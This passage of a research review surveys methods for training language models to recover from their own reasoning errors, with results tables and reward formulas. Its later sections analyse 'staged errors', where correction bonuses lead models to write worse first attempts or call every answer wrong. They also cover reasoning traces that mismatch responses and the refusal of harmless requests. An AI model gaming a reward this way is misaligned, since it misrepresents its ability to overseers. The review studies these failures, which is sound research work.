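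The studies also differ in the amount of training. Ye and colleagues used retry data throughout pretraining, whereas Wu and colleagues trained finished models on about 40,000 examples. Neither study varied these factors one at a time, so we can't tell which matters most. *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (2025) examines only the task, using two structured games to compare training on search traces that backtrack with training on correct solutions.

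If the main problem is where the errors come from, the obvious remedy is to train on the model's own failures, as DAgger does. *Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report* (2026) describes this approach for a model that operates graphical interfaces. A teacher model judges each action and takes over after an error, and the developers collect new errors as the model improves.

### Reflective Recovery

Chen, Pi and colleagues (2026), in *Reflective Recovery*, train a model on its own failures without a teacher. Their method has five steps.

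1. The model attempts each of 3,000 mathematics problems eight times.
2. A program finds the attempts with wrong answers and cuts each one off halfway.
3. The model writes five new continuations from each half-finished attempt.
4. The program keeps the traces that now reach the right answer.
5. The model trains on these traces, with the original first half masked.

They compared this with training on the model's own correct solutions, using 6,000 traces in each case. They ran the comparison on two R1-Distill models, with seven tests covering mathematics, science and programming.

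| Model and test | Before training | Correct solutions | Reflective Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, AIME 2025 | 30.0% | 34.7% | 37.5% |
| 7B, average of seven tests | 42.7% | 45.4% | 46.9% |
| 14B, AIME 2025 | 40.0% | 43.3% | 45.3% |
| 14B, average of seven tests | 52.4% | 55.0% | 56.4% |

Reflective Recovery did better on every test with both models, but by an average of only 1.4 points. Training on correct solutions produced about two-thirds of the total gain.

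Chen and colleagues put more weight on the effect of adding data. When they increased the training set from 8,000 to 10,000 traces, the accuracy of the model trained on correct solutions fell from 35.3% to 30.0% on AIME 2025. Reflective Recovery reached 43.3% with 10,000 traces, but this depended on a second round of data, made by applying the method again to continuations that had failed. With first-round data alone, Reflective Recovery also declined, from 40.0% to 33.3%. The new, harder traces may therefore have prevented the decline, and the baseline received no comparable data.

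Cutting the failed attempts at three-quarters of their length instead of half lowered accuracy on five of the seven tests, raised it on one and left one unchanged. Chen and colleagues suggest that late cuts leave the model with reasoning too flawed to recover from. Replacing 4,000 of 10,000 recovery traces with correct solutions improved scores on four of the five tests reported, mostly by 2 points or less.

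A more serious problem is that nobody checked whether the first half of a failed attempt contained a mistake. The error may have come later, in which case the continuation had nothing to correct. Keeping only the successful continuations makes this more likely. Suppose that 60% of the first halves contain an error, and that continuations succeed 10% of the time from those and 40% of the time from the rest. Then 73% of the traces kept for training would start from a first half without an error. Math-Shepherd's hard labels would mark every first half kept for training as correct.

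After training on 8,000 traces, the Reflective Recovery model wrote "I was wrong" 88 times and "reconsider" 66 times on AIME 2024, compared with 60 and 29 times for the baseline. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that the model monitors its reasoning. They did not report how many of these phrases led to a repair.

### Search, Fail, Recover

*Search, Fail, Recover* uses tasks in which a program can check every step, so the training data shows exactly where each branch failed. The model first learns from correct solutions. It then explores from partly finished ones, starting near the end of a solution and gradually moving back towards the beginning. The checker marks each new step as valid or not, and the results become three kinds of training example:

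- continuing a valid branch
- ending a failed branch with a backtrack command that gives the step to return to and the reason
- continuing from that step after reading a note about the failed branch.

When the trained model issues the command, the software cuts out the failed branch and adds the note. The note quotes the branch's first and last steps so that the model doesn't repeat them.

The clearest test was a maze-like task in which the model saw only the moves available from its current position and had to reach a goal without entering a forbidden spot. In Blocksworld, it had to plan how to rearrange stacks of blocks. The table compares the full method with training on correct solutions only.

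| Task and model | Correct solutions only | Full method |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden maze, Qwen3-0.6B | 3.8% | 76.5% |
| Sudoku, mixed difficulty, Qwen3-4B | 65% | 82% |
| Sudoku, hardest puzzles, Qwen3-4B | 48% | 66% |
| Sudoku with written explanations, mixed difficulty, Qwen3-4B | 31% | 58% |
| Blocksworld, Qwen3-4B | 29.4% | 50.4% |

These gains are much larger than Reflective Recovery's, but the conditions were more favourable. The steps were short and rigidly formatted, the checker made no mistakes, and cutting the text removed the failed reasoning from view. Adding written explanations, which the checker did not verify, lowered Sudoku accuracy for both methods.

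Collecting the failures in rounds also seems to have helped. A fresh copy of the model fine-tuned on all the same data at once solved 69% of the mixed Sudoku puzzles, compared with 82% for the model trained in rounds. This fits the argument for training on a model's current mistakes. The notes about failed branches also raised Sudoku accuracy.

Training on failed branches three times instead of once made the model better at choosing where to return, but usually lowered the share of puzzles it solved in the round-by-round version.

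### Detecting an error or copying the form of a correction

A model can learn to issue corrections without learning when they are needed. Before any training, Qwen3-4B issued an average of 114 backtrack commands per Blocksworld problem and solved none of the problems. After training with the full method, it issued an average of 4.5, but only 14% of them returned to the last correct step before the mistake, compared with 48% in the maze. Mistakes are easier to detect in the maze because the text indicates when the model has reached a dead end. The maze therefore tests whether the model can return to the right step, but hardly tests whether it can detect a mistake unaided.

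Most of the Blocksworld gain came from problems the model solved without backtracking. About a quarter of the problems were solved only by the fully trained model, and backtracking contributed to just over 11% of those successes. Backtracking mattered more for long plans. When plans needed 28 actions, it contributed to about half of the few successes.

Ye and colleagues argue that detecting errors is easy and correcting them is harder, but in their experiments undetected errors also limited accuracy, even though every mistake was of a known kind. When software used the probe's warnings to make a model rewrite suspect sentences, accuracy on the 23-operation problems rose from 78% to only 80%, compared with up to 95% from pretraining on retry data. The probe missed about 40% of the model's mistakes, and a perfect detector improved accuracy much more than the probe did.

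*Beyond Corrected Actions* (2026) separates the two skills more cleanly. A coach reviews an agent's actions and flags its mistakes. One version of the training teaches the agent to respond to the flag with the correct action, and the other teaches it to explain what was wrong. Because the coach supplies the flag in both versions, neither directly trains the agent to notice a mistake by itself.

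## Teaching recovery with reinforcement learning

Written examples contain mistakes that someone chose or collected in advance. In reinforcement learning, the model trains on its own attempts, so the mistakes are its own and change as the model changes. This resembles DAgger, except that the model receives only a reward for each attempt, not the right continuation.

A model that makes errors during training may not learn to correct them. Suppose a model answers each problem twice and the reward depends only on the second answer. If 60 of 100 first answers are right, the model could raise its score to 80 by correcting 20 of the wrong answers. It could also learn to solve those 20 problems on the first attempt and then copy its answer. Both strategies earn the same reward in training, but copying doesn't help when the first answer to a new problem is wrong.

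### Why supervised training fell short

*Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) introduced SCoRe, a method developed at Google DeepMind to teach intrinsic self-correction. Gemini 1.5 Flash attempted a mathematics problem, then received a fixed instruction to correct its solution because there might be an error in it.

The researchers first tried supervised fine-tuning on the model's own attempts. One method, STaR, kept cases where the model had corrected a wrong answer. Another, Pair-SFT, paired a wrong attempt with a right attempt at the same problem. They also tried adding pairs in which both attempts were right, to discourage needless changes. The table shows results on 500 test problems, with the published shares converted into correction and spoiling rates.

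| Training | First attempt | Second attempt | Correction rate | Spoiling rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 9.7% | 30.0% |
| STaR | 55.4% | 41.2% | 12.1% | 35.4% |
| STaR, right pairs added | 53.6% | 54.0% | 5.6% | 4.1% |
| Pair-SFT | 52.4% | 54.2% | 11.3% | 6.9% |
| Pair-SFT, right pairs added | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0 | 0 |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 14.5% | 2.3% |

None of the supervised versions corrected many more errors than the untrained model. Most of them reduced spoiling, but mainly by making the model less likely to change any answer. When right pairs were added to its training data, Pair-SFT never turned a wrong answer into a right one or a right answer into a wrong one. Kumar and colleagues call this behaviour collapse, meaning that the model learns to give its best first answer and then repeat it with few or no edits.

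They also found a distribution shift, in which training changed the model's mistakes while the training examples stayed the same. As Pair-SFT training went on, the model got better at correcting a fixed set of first attempts by the original model, but worse at correcting its own current attempts. The same gap appeared in programming. A model trained with Pair-SFT repaired 59.8% of a set of faulty programs written by another model, almost as many as SCoRe's 60.6%, but when it revised its own programs, its accuracy fell from 56.1% to 54.3%.

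Reinforcement learning with fresh attempts deals with the shift but not with the collapse. When the researchers rewarded only the second attempt, accuracy rose on both attempts, but the gap between them did not grow. The model soon rarely changed its answer.

### SCoRe's two stages

SCoRe's first stage makes copying less profitable. It maximizes

r₂ − β₂D₁,

where r₂ is 1 if the second answer is right and 0 otherwise, and D₁ measures how far the model's first attempts have drifted from those of the original model. The weight β₂ is large enough to hold the first attempts nearly still, so the model can earn more reward only by changing what it writes second.

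The second stage rewards both attempts and relaxes the limit on drift. It also adds an improvement bonus, α(r₂ − r₁), to the second attempt's reward, where r₁ and r₂ are the scores of the first and second answers. Kumar and colleagues set α to 10.

| First answer → second answer | Basic reward for second attempt | Bonus | Total for second attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong → wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong → right | 1 | +10 | 11 |
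| Right → right | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Right → wrong | 0 | −10 | −10 |

With the bonus, the reward for a right second answer is 11 higher than for a wrong one, instead of 1 higher, regardless of the first answer. The second attempt therefore counts for much more in training. The next section covers whether the bonus also favours a wrong first attempt.

### What SCoRe improved

Before training with SCoRe, revision lowered the model's score on the mathematics test by 11.2 points. After training, revision raised the score by 4.4 points, an improvement of 15.6. Most of that improvement, 14.4 points, came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones, which the original model did on 79 problems and the trained model on 7. The other 1.2 points came from correcting more wrong answers, 29 instead of 23.

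The programming results are better evidence of repair. Kumar and colleagues trained Gemini 1.0 Pro on one set of programming tasks and tested it on another, HumanEval. First-attempt accuracy fell slightly, from 53.7% to 52.4%, but second-attempt accuracy rose from 56.7% to 64.6%. The correction rate rose from 17% to 32%, and the spoiling rate fell from 9% to 6%.

Even a successful correction may not show what the model noticed. One printed problem asks for the remainder when (n + 2)(n + 4)(n + 6) is divided by 7, given that n leaves remainder 2. In its first attempt, the model multiplied 4 × 6 × 8 to get 192 but wrongly gave the remainder as 1. In its second, it replaced 8 with its remainder, 1, and got the right answer, 3, from 4 × 6 × 1 = 24. It did not mention the mistake, because it had been told to give only a solution. The model may have found the faulty step or simply solved the problem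 again in an easier way.

To find out which parts of SCoRe mattered, the researchers removed or replaced them one at a time.

| Version | First attempt | Second attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Full SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% |
| No improvement bonus | 60.0% | 62.6% |
| No first stage | 59.2% | 61.4% |
| STaR in place of reinforcement learning in the second stage | 56.2% | 58.4% |
| Reinforcement learning on single attempts | 61.8% | 59.4% |

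Every part seems to help, but removing the bonus lowered accuracy by only 1.8 points, or nine problems out of 500, which could be partly chance. Ordinary reinforcement learning, in the last row, is a stricter comparison than the untrained model. It reached 61.8% with one attempt, so SCoRe's extra training and second attempt gained 2.6 points over it.

Revising a solution also has to help more than generating another independent one. Kumar and colleagues generated 32 solutions per problem and took the most common answer. Accuracy rose by 7.4 points when all 32 were independent, and by 10.5 when 16 were independent and the other 16 were revisions of them. This is good evidence that the revisions helped more than additional independent solutions would have. Revising more than once added only a little more accuracy.

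### Where the recipe fails in small models

Cho, Kang and colleagues (2025) tried SCoRe's first stage on Qwen2.5-1.5B in *Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models*. The penalty for drift in the first attempt grew out of control, the reward fell to zero and training collapsed. Another small model failed in the same way.

The researchers attribute the collapse to the small model's two attempts being nearly identical. When the second program was wrong, Qwen had made minimal changes 93% of the time, compared with 32% for Gemini 1.5 Flash. If the attempts are that similar, a penalty for changing the first also discourages changes to the second, while the reward encourages them. To test this, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen on its own first attempts paired with Gemini's second attempts, so that it learned to write two different programs. SCoRe's penalty then no longer caused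 a collapse. SCoRe therefore seems to need a model that already revises its work to some extent.

Cho and colleagues replaced the penalty with a different reward. Both attempts receive the same total,

R = 0.5r₁ + (r₂ − r₁),

where r₁ and r₂ are now the shares of software tests that each program passes. Two fully right attempts earn 0.5, and a right attempt followed by a completely wrong one earns −0.5. A completely wrong attempt followed by a right one earns 1, so this formula too could favour a bad start. With this reward, Qwen's accuracy on the programming set MBPP went from 45.0% at the first attempt to 54.2% at the second, a correction rate of 20% and a spoiling rate of 4%. When they trained only the second attempt, the figures were 46.4% and 48.6%.

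Some of these corrections were shallow. In one printed example, the first program's logic was already right, but its function's name did not match the one used in the tests, and the second attempt changed the name.

### Starting from a planted mistake

SCoRe has to discourage the model from earning its reward by getting the first attempt right and copying it. Another approach removes that option by starting the model from a partial trace that already contains a mistake. In the theatre example, the software would place "17 × 24 = 398 seats" at the start of the trace and mask those tokens. The model would then write 16 continuations, and the software would reward those that end at 1,050 euros. Because all 16 share the mistake, any difference in their rewards must come from what the model wrote afterwards.

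Starting a model from the opening of a failed attempt can make easy problems useful for training again. If a model solves a problem 95% of the time, all 16 attempts in a group will be right 44% of the time. They then all earn the same reward, so subtracting the group's average leaves nothing to learn from. In *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*, Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) sampled 128 answers to each of 7,500 mathematics problems from R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and found 2,147 problems with between one and seven wrong answers. For each of these, they cut one failed attempt at nine different lengths and kept the opening from which the model's success rate was closest to 50%.

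The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics tests after reinforcement learning on different problems.

| Training problems | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No further training | 40.6% |
| The 2,147 nearly solved problems | 40.7% |
| The same problems, starting from failed openings | 44.5% |
| 2,147 new problems of medium difficulty | 44.0% |

Problems that had taught the model almost nothing became useful for training when failed openings were planted in them. But new problems that the model solved about half the time helped nearly as much without planted openings. The higher accuracy could therefore come from rewards that vary more rather than from better recovery.

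Kim and colleagues also tested recovery more directly by giving the models misleading openings. Accuracy fell less in the model trained on failed openings than in the others. That model also benefited slightly less from correct openings, which suggests that it had become a little too likely to abandon sound work. Once accuracy stopped rising, the researchers collected new failures from the trained model and repeated the process, and accuracy rose further.

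Like Reflective Recovery, this method doesn't check whether an opening contains an actual mistake. But it chooses openings that lower the success rate to about half, which at least shows that they mislead the model. Choosing them this way made little difference, since cutting every failed attempt off halfway gave 44.3%.

### Whose mistakes to plant

In contrast, Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *DenoiseRL*, took their wrong openings from a weaker model. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct wrote failed solutions to mathematics problems, and two larger Qwen3 models learned to continue from them. The method adjusts the length of each opening as training proceeds. If a is the share of continuations that succeed and ρ is the share of the failed solution that the model starts from, then

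new ρ = ρ + 0.2(a − 0.75).

If all the continuations succeed, the opening grows by 5% of the failed solution's length. If only half succeed, it shrinks by the same amount. It never exceeds half the failed solution.

Average accuracy on five tests was 1.9 to 2.6 points higher than with ordinary reinforcement learning, depending on the model and algorithm. The researchers also compared several kinds of opening for the 4-billion-parameter model.

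| Opening | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 39.6% |
| Correct, by the weaker model | 36.6% |
| Random tokens | 40.5% |
| Wrong, by the same model before training | 40.7% |
| Wrong, by the weaker model | 42.2% |

Correct openings gave worse results than no openings, probably because the model could earn its reward by following them and got less practice at starting a solution itself. The gain therefore doesn't come simply from giving the model part of a solution. But random tokens produced about a third of the gain, so some of the benefit may come from practice at ignoring any disruption.

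The mistakes in the fourth row came from a frozen copy of the model, and the model outgrew them, so the row is weaker evidence against training on a model's own mistakes than it seems. In a separate run with openings of fixed length, the model's old errors at first lowered its accuracy more than a weaker model's errors did. But between steps 1,000 and 1,200 they lowered it less, by 2.2 points compared with 3.9. This fits Kim and colleagues' finding that fresh failures helped once progress had stalled.

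### Calculation errors and reasoning errors

The type of planted mistake may also matter. *Can Large Language Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?* (Amjith, Dusad and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o-mini to write opening steps with a single error in each. Calculation errors included wrong signs and dropped terms, while reasoning errors included misapplied rules and unjustified inferences. In one test problem, the opening gave each angle of a regular polygon with n sides as 180n/(n − 2) degrees instead of 180(n − 2)/n.

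The researchers trained Qwen3-4B from these openings, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and −1 for a wrong one. They then tested each version on 100 problems, with and without a planted error.

| Training | Ordinary problems | Problems with a planted error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 20% |
| Reinforcement learning, no planted errors | 41% | 19% |
| Calculation errors planted | 37% | 21% |
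| Reasoning errors planted | 38% | 23% |
| Both types planted | 41% | 24% |

The standard error of each score in the last column is about 4 points, so none of the differences between training methods is reliable. The ranking is still plausible, because fixing a calculation error only requires recalculating, while fixing a reasoning error requires checking whether a step follows, which may help with a wider range of mistakes. Amjith and colleagues also suggest that ordinary reinforcement learning makes models more vulnerable to misleading openings, but the fall from 20% to 19% is a difference of one problem.

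Ordinary reinforcement learning raised accuracy on normal problems by 10 points but did not improve recovery from planted errors. Even the best version solved only 24% of problems with a planted error, compared with 41% without one.

### Unsafe and over-cautious reasoning

The same idea has produced much larger effects in safety training, where the goal is an appropriate response instead of a correct number. *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes RECAP, which starts the model's trace with reasoning that favours helping with a harmful request or refusing a harmless one. The model earns a high reward only if it turns away from that reasoning and responds appropriately. The planted text is excluded from the loss.

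The researchers trained on 2,000 such requests and 3,000 ordinary mathematics problems. The table compares the results for R1-Distill-Llama-8B with those from reinforcement learning on the same data without planted reasoning.

| Test | Before training | No planted reasoning | RECAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, safe responses | 57.8% | 96.8% | 99.7% |
| The same requests with unsafe reasoning planted | 45.1% | 79.2% | 98.7% |
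| Disguised harmful requests, safe responses | 24.4% | 72.9% | 88.8% |
| Harmless requests, helpfulness score | 90.4 | 78.0 | 91.9 |
| MATH500, accuracy | 81.0% | 82.2% | 83.6% |

The test in the second row most resembles the training, so a large gain there is unsurprising. The third row is stronger evidence because the researchers planted no reasoning in that test. Ordinary reinforcement learning also made this model less helpful with harmless requests, but RECAP did not. The mathematics score was slightly higher on problems with nothing planted, but the gain is too small to show that learning to recover from unsafe reasoning also helps a model recover from mathematical errors.

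Further experiments gave results similar to those from *DenoiseRL*. Planting safe reasoning worked worse than planting none. Planting unsafe reasoning in every harmful request also worked worse than planting it in half of them, apparently because the model got no practice at starting well without planted reasoning.

RECAP's reward covers only the final response, so the reasoning before it can remain unsafe. Zhou, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models*, found that this happens often. They call a mismatch between the reasoning and the response "deceptive safety alignment", although they don't measure intent. A similar mismatch, unrelated to safety, occurs when a theatre trace ends at 1,020 euros but the answer below it is 1,050.

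Their method, SARA, keeps planted reasoning in half the training data but also scores the trace. For a harmful request, the reward is

½S(1 − k/N) + ½A,

where S and A are safety scores from 0 to 1 for the trace and the response, N is the number of sentences in the trace, and k is the number that come before the first sentence to recognise the harm and turn away from it. If a 20-sentence trace has four sentences before that point, with S at 0.9 and A at 1, the reward is 0.86. If no sentence recognises the harm, the trace earns nothing and the reward is 0.5.

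On harmful requests with planted unsafe reasoning, an 8-billion-parameter model recognised the harm in 75.1% of its reasoning traces with SARA, compared with 57.8% with RECAP. However, its share of safe responses was lower with SARA, at 97.4% compared with 99.4%. For a 14-billion-parameter model, SARA increased recognition by less, from 70.9% to 77.0%, and the share of safe responses fell from 99.0% to 95.9%.

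The improvement in the traces should be interpreted with some caution, because the same kind of automated judge scored the sentences in training and in the test. The model may have learned to write the sort of sentence that this judge accepts.

### Preferring a correction to carrying on

All these methods reward an outcome, or a judgement of a whole trace. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* instead compares two ways of continuing after a wrong step. In the theatre trace, the model has just written 17 × 24 = 398. The preferred continuation, c, reports an error and gives 408. The rejected one, w, carries on with 398 − 58 = 340. Training minimizes

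L = −log σ(β[log(π(c)/π₀(c)) − log(π(w)/π₀(w))]).

π is the probability that the model assigns to a continuation, given the problem and all the steps so far, including the wrong one. π₀ is the probability from a frozen copy of the model, β sets the strength of the preference, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. At the start, the two models assign the same probabilities, so the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the correction and halves the probability of carrying on, the loss falls to 0.41 with β at 0.5.

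An earlier stage uses a similar comparison to teach the model to prefer a correct next step to a wrong one when the steps so far are correct. The researchers describe both stages as reinforcement learning, but the comparisons come from a fixed dataset that they used for all seven models tested. The mistakes in it are not the ones each model currently makes, so the objection about distribution shift applies here too.

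Across the seven models, accuracy rose by an average of 1.1 points on MATH and 0.7 on GSM8K. The earlier kind of training alone, which doesn't teach correction, raised it by about 0.9 and 0.3, so learning to correct added only 0.2 to 0.4 points on average. Without the earlier stage, one 7-billion-parameter model scored 53.1% on MATH, slightly below its 53.9% before any of this training; a preference for fixing wrong steps helps little when a model can't reliably write the right ones.

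Flagging more errors did not raise accuracy either. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, two earlier methods flagged 50% and 55% of wrong steps but scored about 49% on MATH, below the untrained model's 50.4%. The new method flagged 33% and scored 51.0%. Adding a stronger model's explanations of the errors to the training data raised these figures to 36% and 51.7%.

### Reinforcement learning after corrupted examples

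Developers often fine-tune a model on written traces before reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* suggests that mistakes in those traces may have little effect on what comes later. The researchers fine-tuned OLMo-2-1B, a 1-billion-parameter model, on GSM8K traces with six types of mistake, such as a wrong operator or a missing step. A program carried each mistake through the rest of the calculation. The researchers also varied the share of corrupted traces, the position of the mistake and whether the trace, the final answer or both were wrong. This produced 361 training sets, including the original.

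After fine-tuning alone, accuracy was 43.6% with clean traces and averaged 13.8% when every trace was corrupted. These figures count a problem as solved if at least one of two attempts is right. Reinforcement learning with correct final answers raised accuracy to about 60% at every level of corruption. The worst corrupted set ended 1.8 points below the clean one.

Outcome reward can therefore undo bad habits from earlier training, at least in a small model on school word problems. But the corrupted traces contained no corrections, and the study measured final accuracy, so the models may have stopped making the mistakes rather than learned to correct them. The researchers also found almost no correlation between accuracy before and after reinforcement learning, which is to be expected when nearly all the models finish with about the same score.

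More surprisingly, fine-tuning on examples with almost no reasoning in them also helped. A model fine-tuned on eight three-line traces, each with a false sum such as 655 + 115 = 26, reached 69.3% accuracy after reinforcement learning, compared with 60.7% after fine-tuning on clean GSM8K traces and 35.0% with no fine-tuning. The researchers conclude that the model learns mainly the layout of a trace from the examples and finds the reasoning during reinforcement learning.

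Part of the gap arose because the scoring program accepted answers only in an exact format, which the model without examples often failed to produce. With 32 attempts per problem instead of two, that model solved 80.1% of the problems, less than 10 points behind the others.

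## Whether rewarding correction produces staged errors

SCoRe's improvement bonus gives a second attempt extra reward for scoring higher than the first. A model can earn it by doing better on the second attempt or by doing worse on the first. A staged error is a mistake that training makes more frequent because correcting it earns reward. The term doesn't imply that the model intends the mistake.

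In the theatre problem, a model that can already multiply 17 by 24 might learn to write 398 first and then correct it to 408. Anyone counting corrections would record a success, but the model would be no better at repairing mistakes it can't avoid, and its first answers would be worse than before training.

### When a wrong first attempt pays

Let r₁ and r₂ be the scores of the two attempts, 1 for right and 0 for wrong. If each attempt earns its own score and the bonus is α(r₂ − r₁), the total is

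r₁ + r₂ + α(r₂ − r₁) = (1 − α)r₁ + (1 + α)r₂.

A correct first attempt raises the total if α is below 1, makes no difference if α is 1, and lowers it if α is above 1.

| First answer → second answer | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong → wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong → right | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 11 |
| Right → right | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Right → wrong | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | −9 |

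With α = 10, as in SCoRe, a wrong answer followed by a right one earns a reward of 11, while two right answers earn 2.

A wrong first attempt is still a gamble, because the second may fail too. Suppose the second attempt is right with probability q_R after a right first attempt and q_W after a wrong one. A wrong first attempt then has the higher expected total when

q_R − q_W < (α − 1)/(α + 1).

At α = 10 the limit is 9/11, or about 0.82. After training, SCoRe's model kept 97.7% of its right mathematics answers and corrected 14.5% of its wrong ones, a difference of about 0.83. This is just above the limit, so its ordinary mistakes would have brought slightly less reward than right first answers. But a model can correct some mistakes nearly every time, especially those it could easily have avoided, and such a reward would encourage these.

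Some rewards give the first attempt less weight than the second. If that weight is γ and the bonus for correcting a wrong answer is α, a wrong answer followed by a right one earns more than two right answers whenever α is greater than γ. When γ is 0, this is true for any positive bonus.

### Which tokens the bonus reaches

These totals affect the first attempt only if training credits them to the first attempt's tokens. The discount factor, the number by which training multiplies a later reward before crediting it to an earlier action, determines how much they receive. The first attempt's tokens would receive the full 11 or 2 if the discount factor between attempts were 1, but only r₁ if it were 0. With a factor of 0, a right first answer would therefore always receive a higher reward than a wrong one, however large α was.

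SCoRe does not necessarily reward bad first attempts, because Kumar and colleagues add the bonus for correction to the second attempt's reward. If each attempt is credited only with its own reward, the bonus is not credited to the first attempt's tokens and only increases the reward for a correct second answer.

The results fit this harmless case. First-attempt accuracy in mathematics rose to the same level with and without the bonus, and the fall in programming was only two of the test's 164 problems.

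In *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, Abbasloo and Cheng (2026) trained two other models with SCoRe's method, also setting α to 10. Averaged over nine benchmarks, first-answer accuracy rose from 53.3% to 55.3% for Qwen3-8B and from 27.0% to 32.9% for Gemma-2 9B. The other training methods they tried took Gemma to about 37%. SCoRe's smaller gain may come from its first stage, which held first attempts close to the original model's for half of the training.

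### A bonus of 0.1 in chart reproduction

The clearest case of staging comes from Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MM-ReCoder*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to look at a picture of a chart and write a program that reproduces it. Software ran the first program and returned the resulting image or an error message, and the model then wrote a second program. The reward was

r₂ + γr₁ + η if r₂ is greater than r₁, and r₂ + γr₁ otherwise.

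The scores r₁ and r₂ range from 0 to 1 and mainly measure how closely each chart's type, layout, text and colours match the original. The table gives similar scores out of 100 on a separate test.

| Training | First attempt | Second attempt | Charts improved | Program repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second attempt rewarded (γ = 0, η = 0) | 81.8 | 83.9 | 3.4% | 46.9% |
| Bonus added (γ = 0, η = 0.1) | 66.7 | 84.3 | 87.5% | 0.3% |
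| Bonus added, first attempt also rewarded (γ = 0.5, η = 0.1) | 85.0 | 85.5 | 2.2% | 55.6% |
| Shared first attempt | 79.8 | 82.6 | 14.4% | 16.8% |
| Shared first attempt, then γ = 0 and η = 0 | 83.7 | 86.0 | 12.1% | 21.6% |

The bonus lowered the first attempt's score by 15 points and raised the second's by only 0.4. Neither of the first two rows includes a reward for the first attempt, so the lack of that reward can't explain the difference. The scores show that training made poor first outputs more common, but not that the model produced them intentionally, which is how Tang and colleagues describe it.

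The staging model would rank far above the others if self-correction were measured by the gain between attempts. It improved by 17.6 points, while the method in the last row improved by 2.3 points but produced better final charts.

Such a small bonus was enough because no other part of the reward counteracted it. The training algorithm also divides rewards by their standard deviation within each group of eight attempts, so a difference of 0.1 can have a large effect once the second attempts all score about the same.

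Rewarding the first attempt at half weight prevented the collapse, but the model then repeated its first program more than half the time. This reward still has a loophole in theory, because the bonus doesn't depend on the size of the improvement. Lowering the first chart's score by 0.05 would reduce the reward by 0.025 but could add a bonus of 0.1. Any drop smaller than 0.2 could raise the total reward. The trained model did not exploit this, since it improved only 2.2% of its charts.

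Tang and colleagues' remedy was to hold the first attempt constant. In the first stage, the model writes one program and then eight different revisions of it, and training changes only how it writes the revisions. The second stage trains both attempts but rewards only the final score, with no bonus. The resulting model improved 12.1% of its charts and made 8.2% worse. The gains were modest, but they did not come from worse first attempts.

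### Part-level visual grounding

A similar collapse occurred in a model trained to find parts of objects in pictures, such as the handle of a mug. *Reasoning-Guided Part-Level Visual Grounding via Reinforcement Learning* (Mehrab, Alomari and colleagues, 2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter model that draws a box around the part, criticises its own answer and then gives a final box. The main score is the area the predicted and correct boxes share, divided by the area they cover together, so a perfect box scores 1.

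The full reward includes the scores of both boxes and an improvement bonus. The model earns the bonus only if its final box scores higher than both its first box and a box from SAM 3, a separate image-segmentation model. When the researchers removed the SAM 3 comparison, the first box's score rose and then collapsed towards zero.

It isn't clear whether that run still rewarded the first answer. Mehrab and colleagues present the run as a test of both the reward for the first answer and the baseline, but they describe removing only the baseline. To see why this matters, suppose the final box scores 0.8 and SAM 3's box scores 0.6. The rewards for the two boxes and the bonus then add up as follows, with a common weight of 2 left out.

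| First box's score | First box rewarded, no baseline | First box rewarded, baseline | First box not rewarded, no baseline | First box not rewarded, baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.8 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

If the run still rewarded the first box, the bonus was equivalent to α = 1, and the total reward was 1.6 whatever the first box scored. The reward then gave no incentive to keep the first answer accurate or to make it worse, so the collapse would be drift and not strictly staging. If the run did not reward the first box, every reduction in its score increased the total reward.

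The table also shows that the baseline works only together with a reward for the first answer. With both, a better first box raises the total reward until the box reaches SAM 3's level, and above that level the first box makes no difference. If SAM 3 finds nothing in a picture, the baseline is 0 and no longer protects against staged errors.

With the full reward, first answers stayed accurate throughout training, but the model gradually stopped revising them. By the end, it scored 75.56 with the self-check and 75.40 when asked for a single answer. A version trained without self-checking scored 73.98. The reward for correction therefore mainly improved first answers, which is useful but does not teach the model to recover from mistakes.

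### Rewarding a model's verdict on its own answer

Rewards other than an improvement bonus can also encourage bad first answers. In *PAG*, Jiang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) trained models to answer a mathematics problem, judge the answer, and write a new one only if they judged the first wrong. Each correct answer and each accurate judgement earned a reward of 1.

In one experiment, Jiang and colleagues removed the reward for the first answer and instead credited that answer with the reward for the judgement that followed. The model soon called almost every answer wrong. They explain that it could write an arbitrary first answer, correctly judge it wrong and then improve it. Suppose a model gets 60% of its first answers right and judges 80% of them accurately, with a reward of 1 for each success. It earns 0.8 on average for its judgements, but would earn nearly 1 by writing arbitrary answers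 and calling them all wrong. If the first answer were rewarded as well, it would earn 1.4 on average by trying to answer correctly and about 1 by writing arbitrary answers.

The explanation is plausible, but the report of this experiment contradicts itself. It describes a model that calls almost every answer wrong, yet it also states that the share of wrong answers the model recognised fell to zero.

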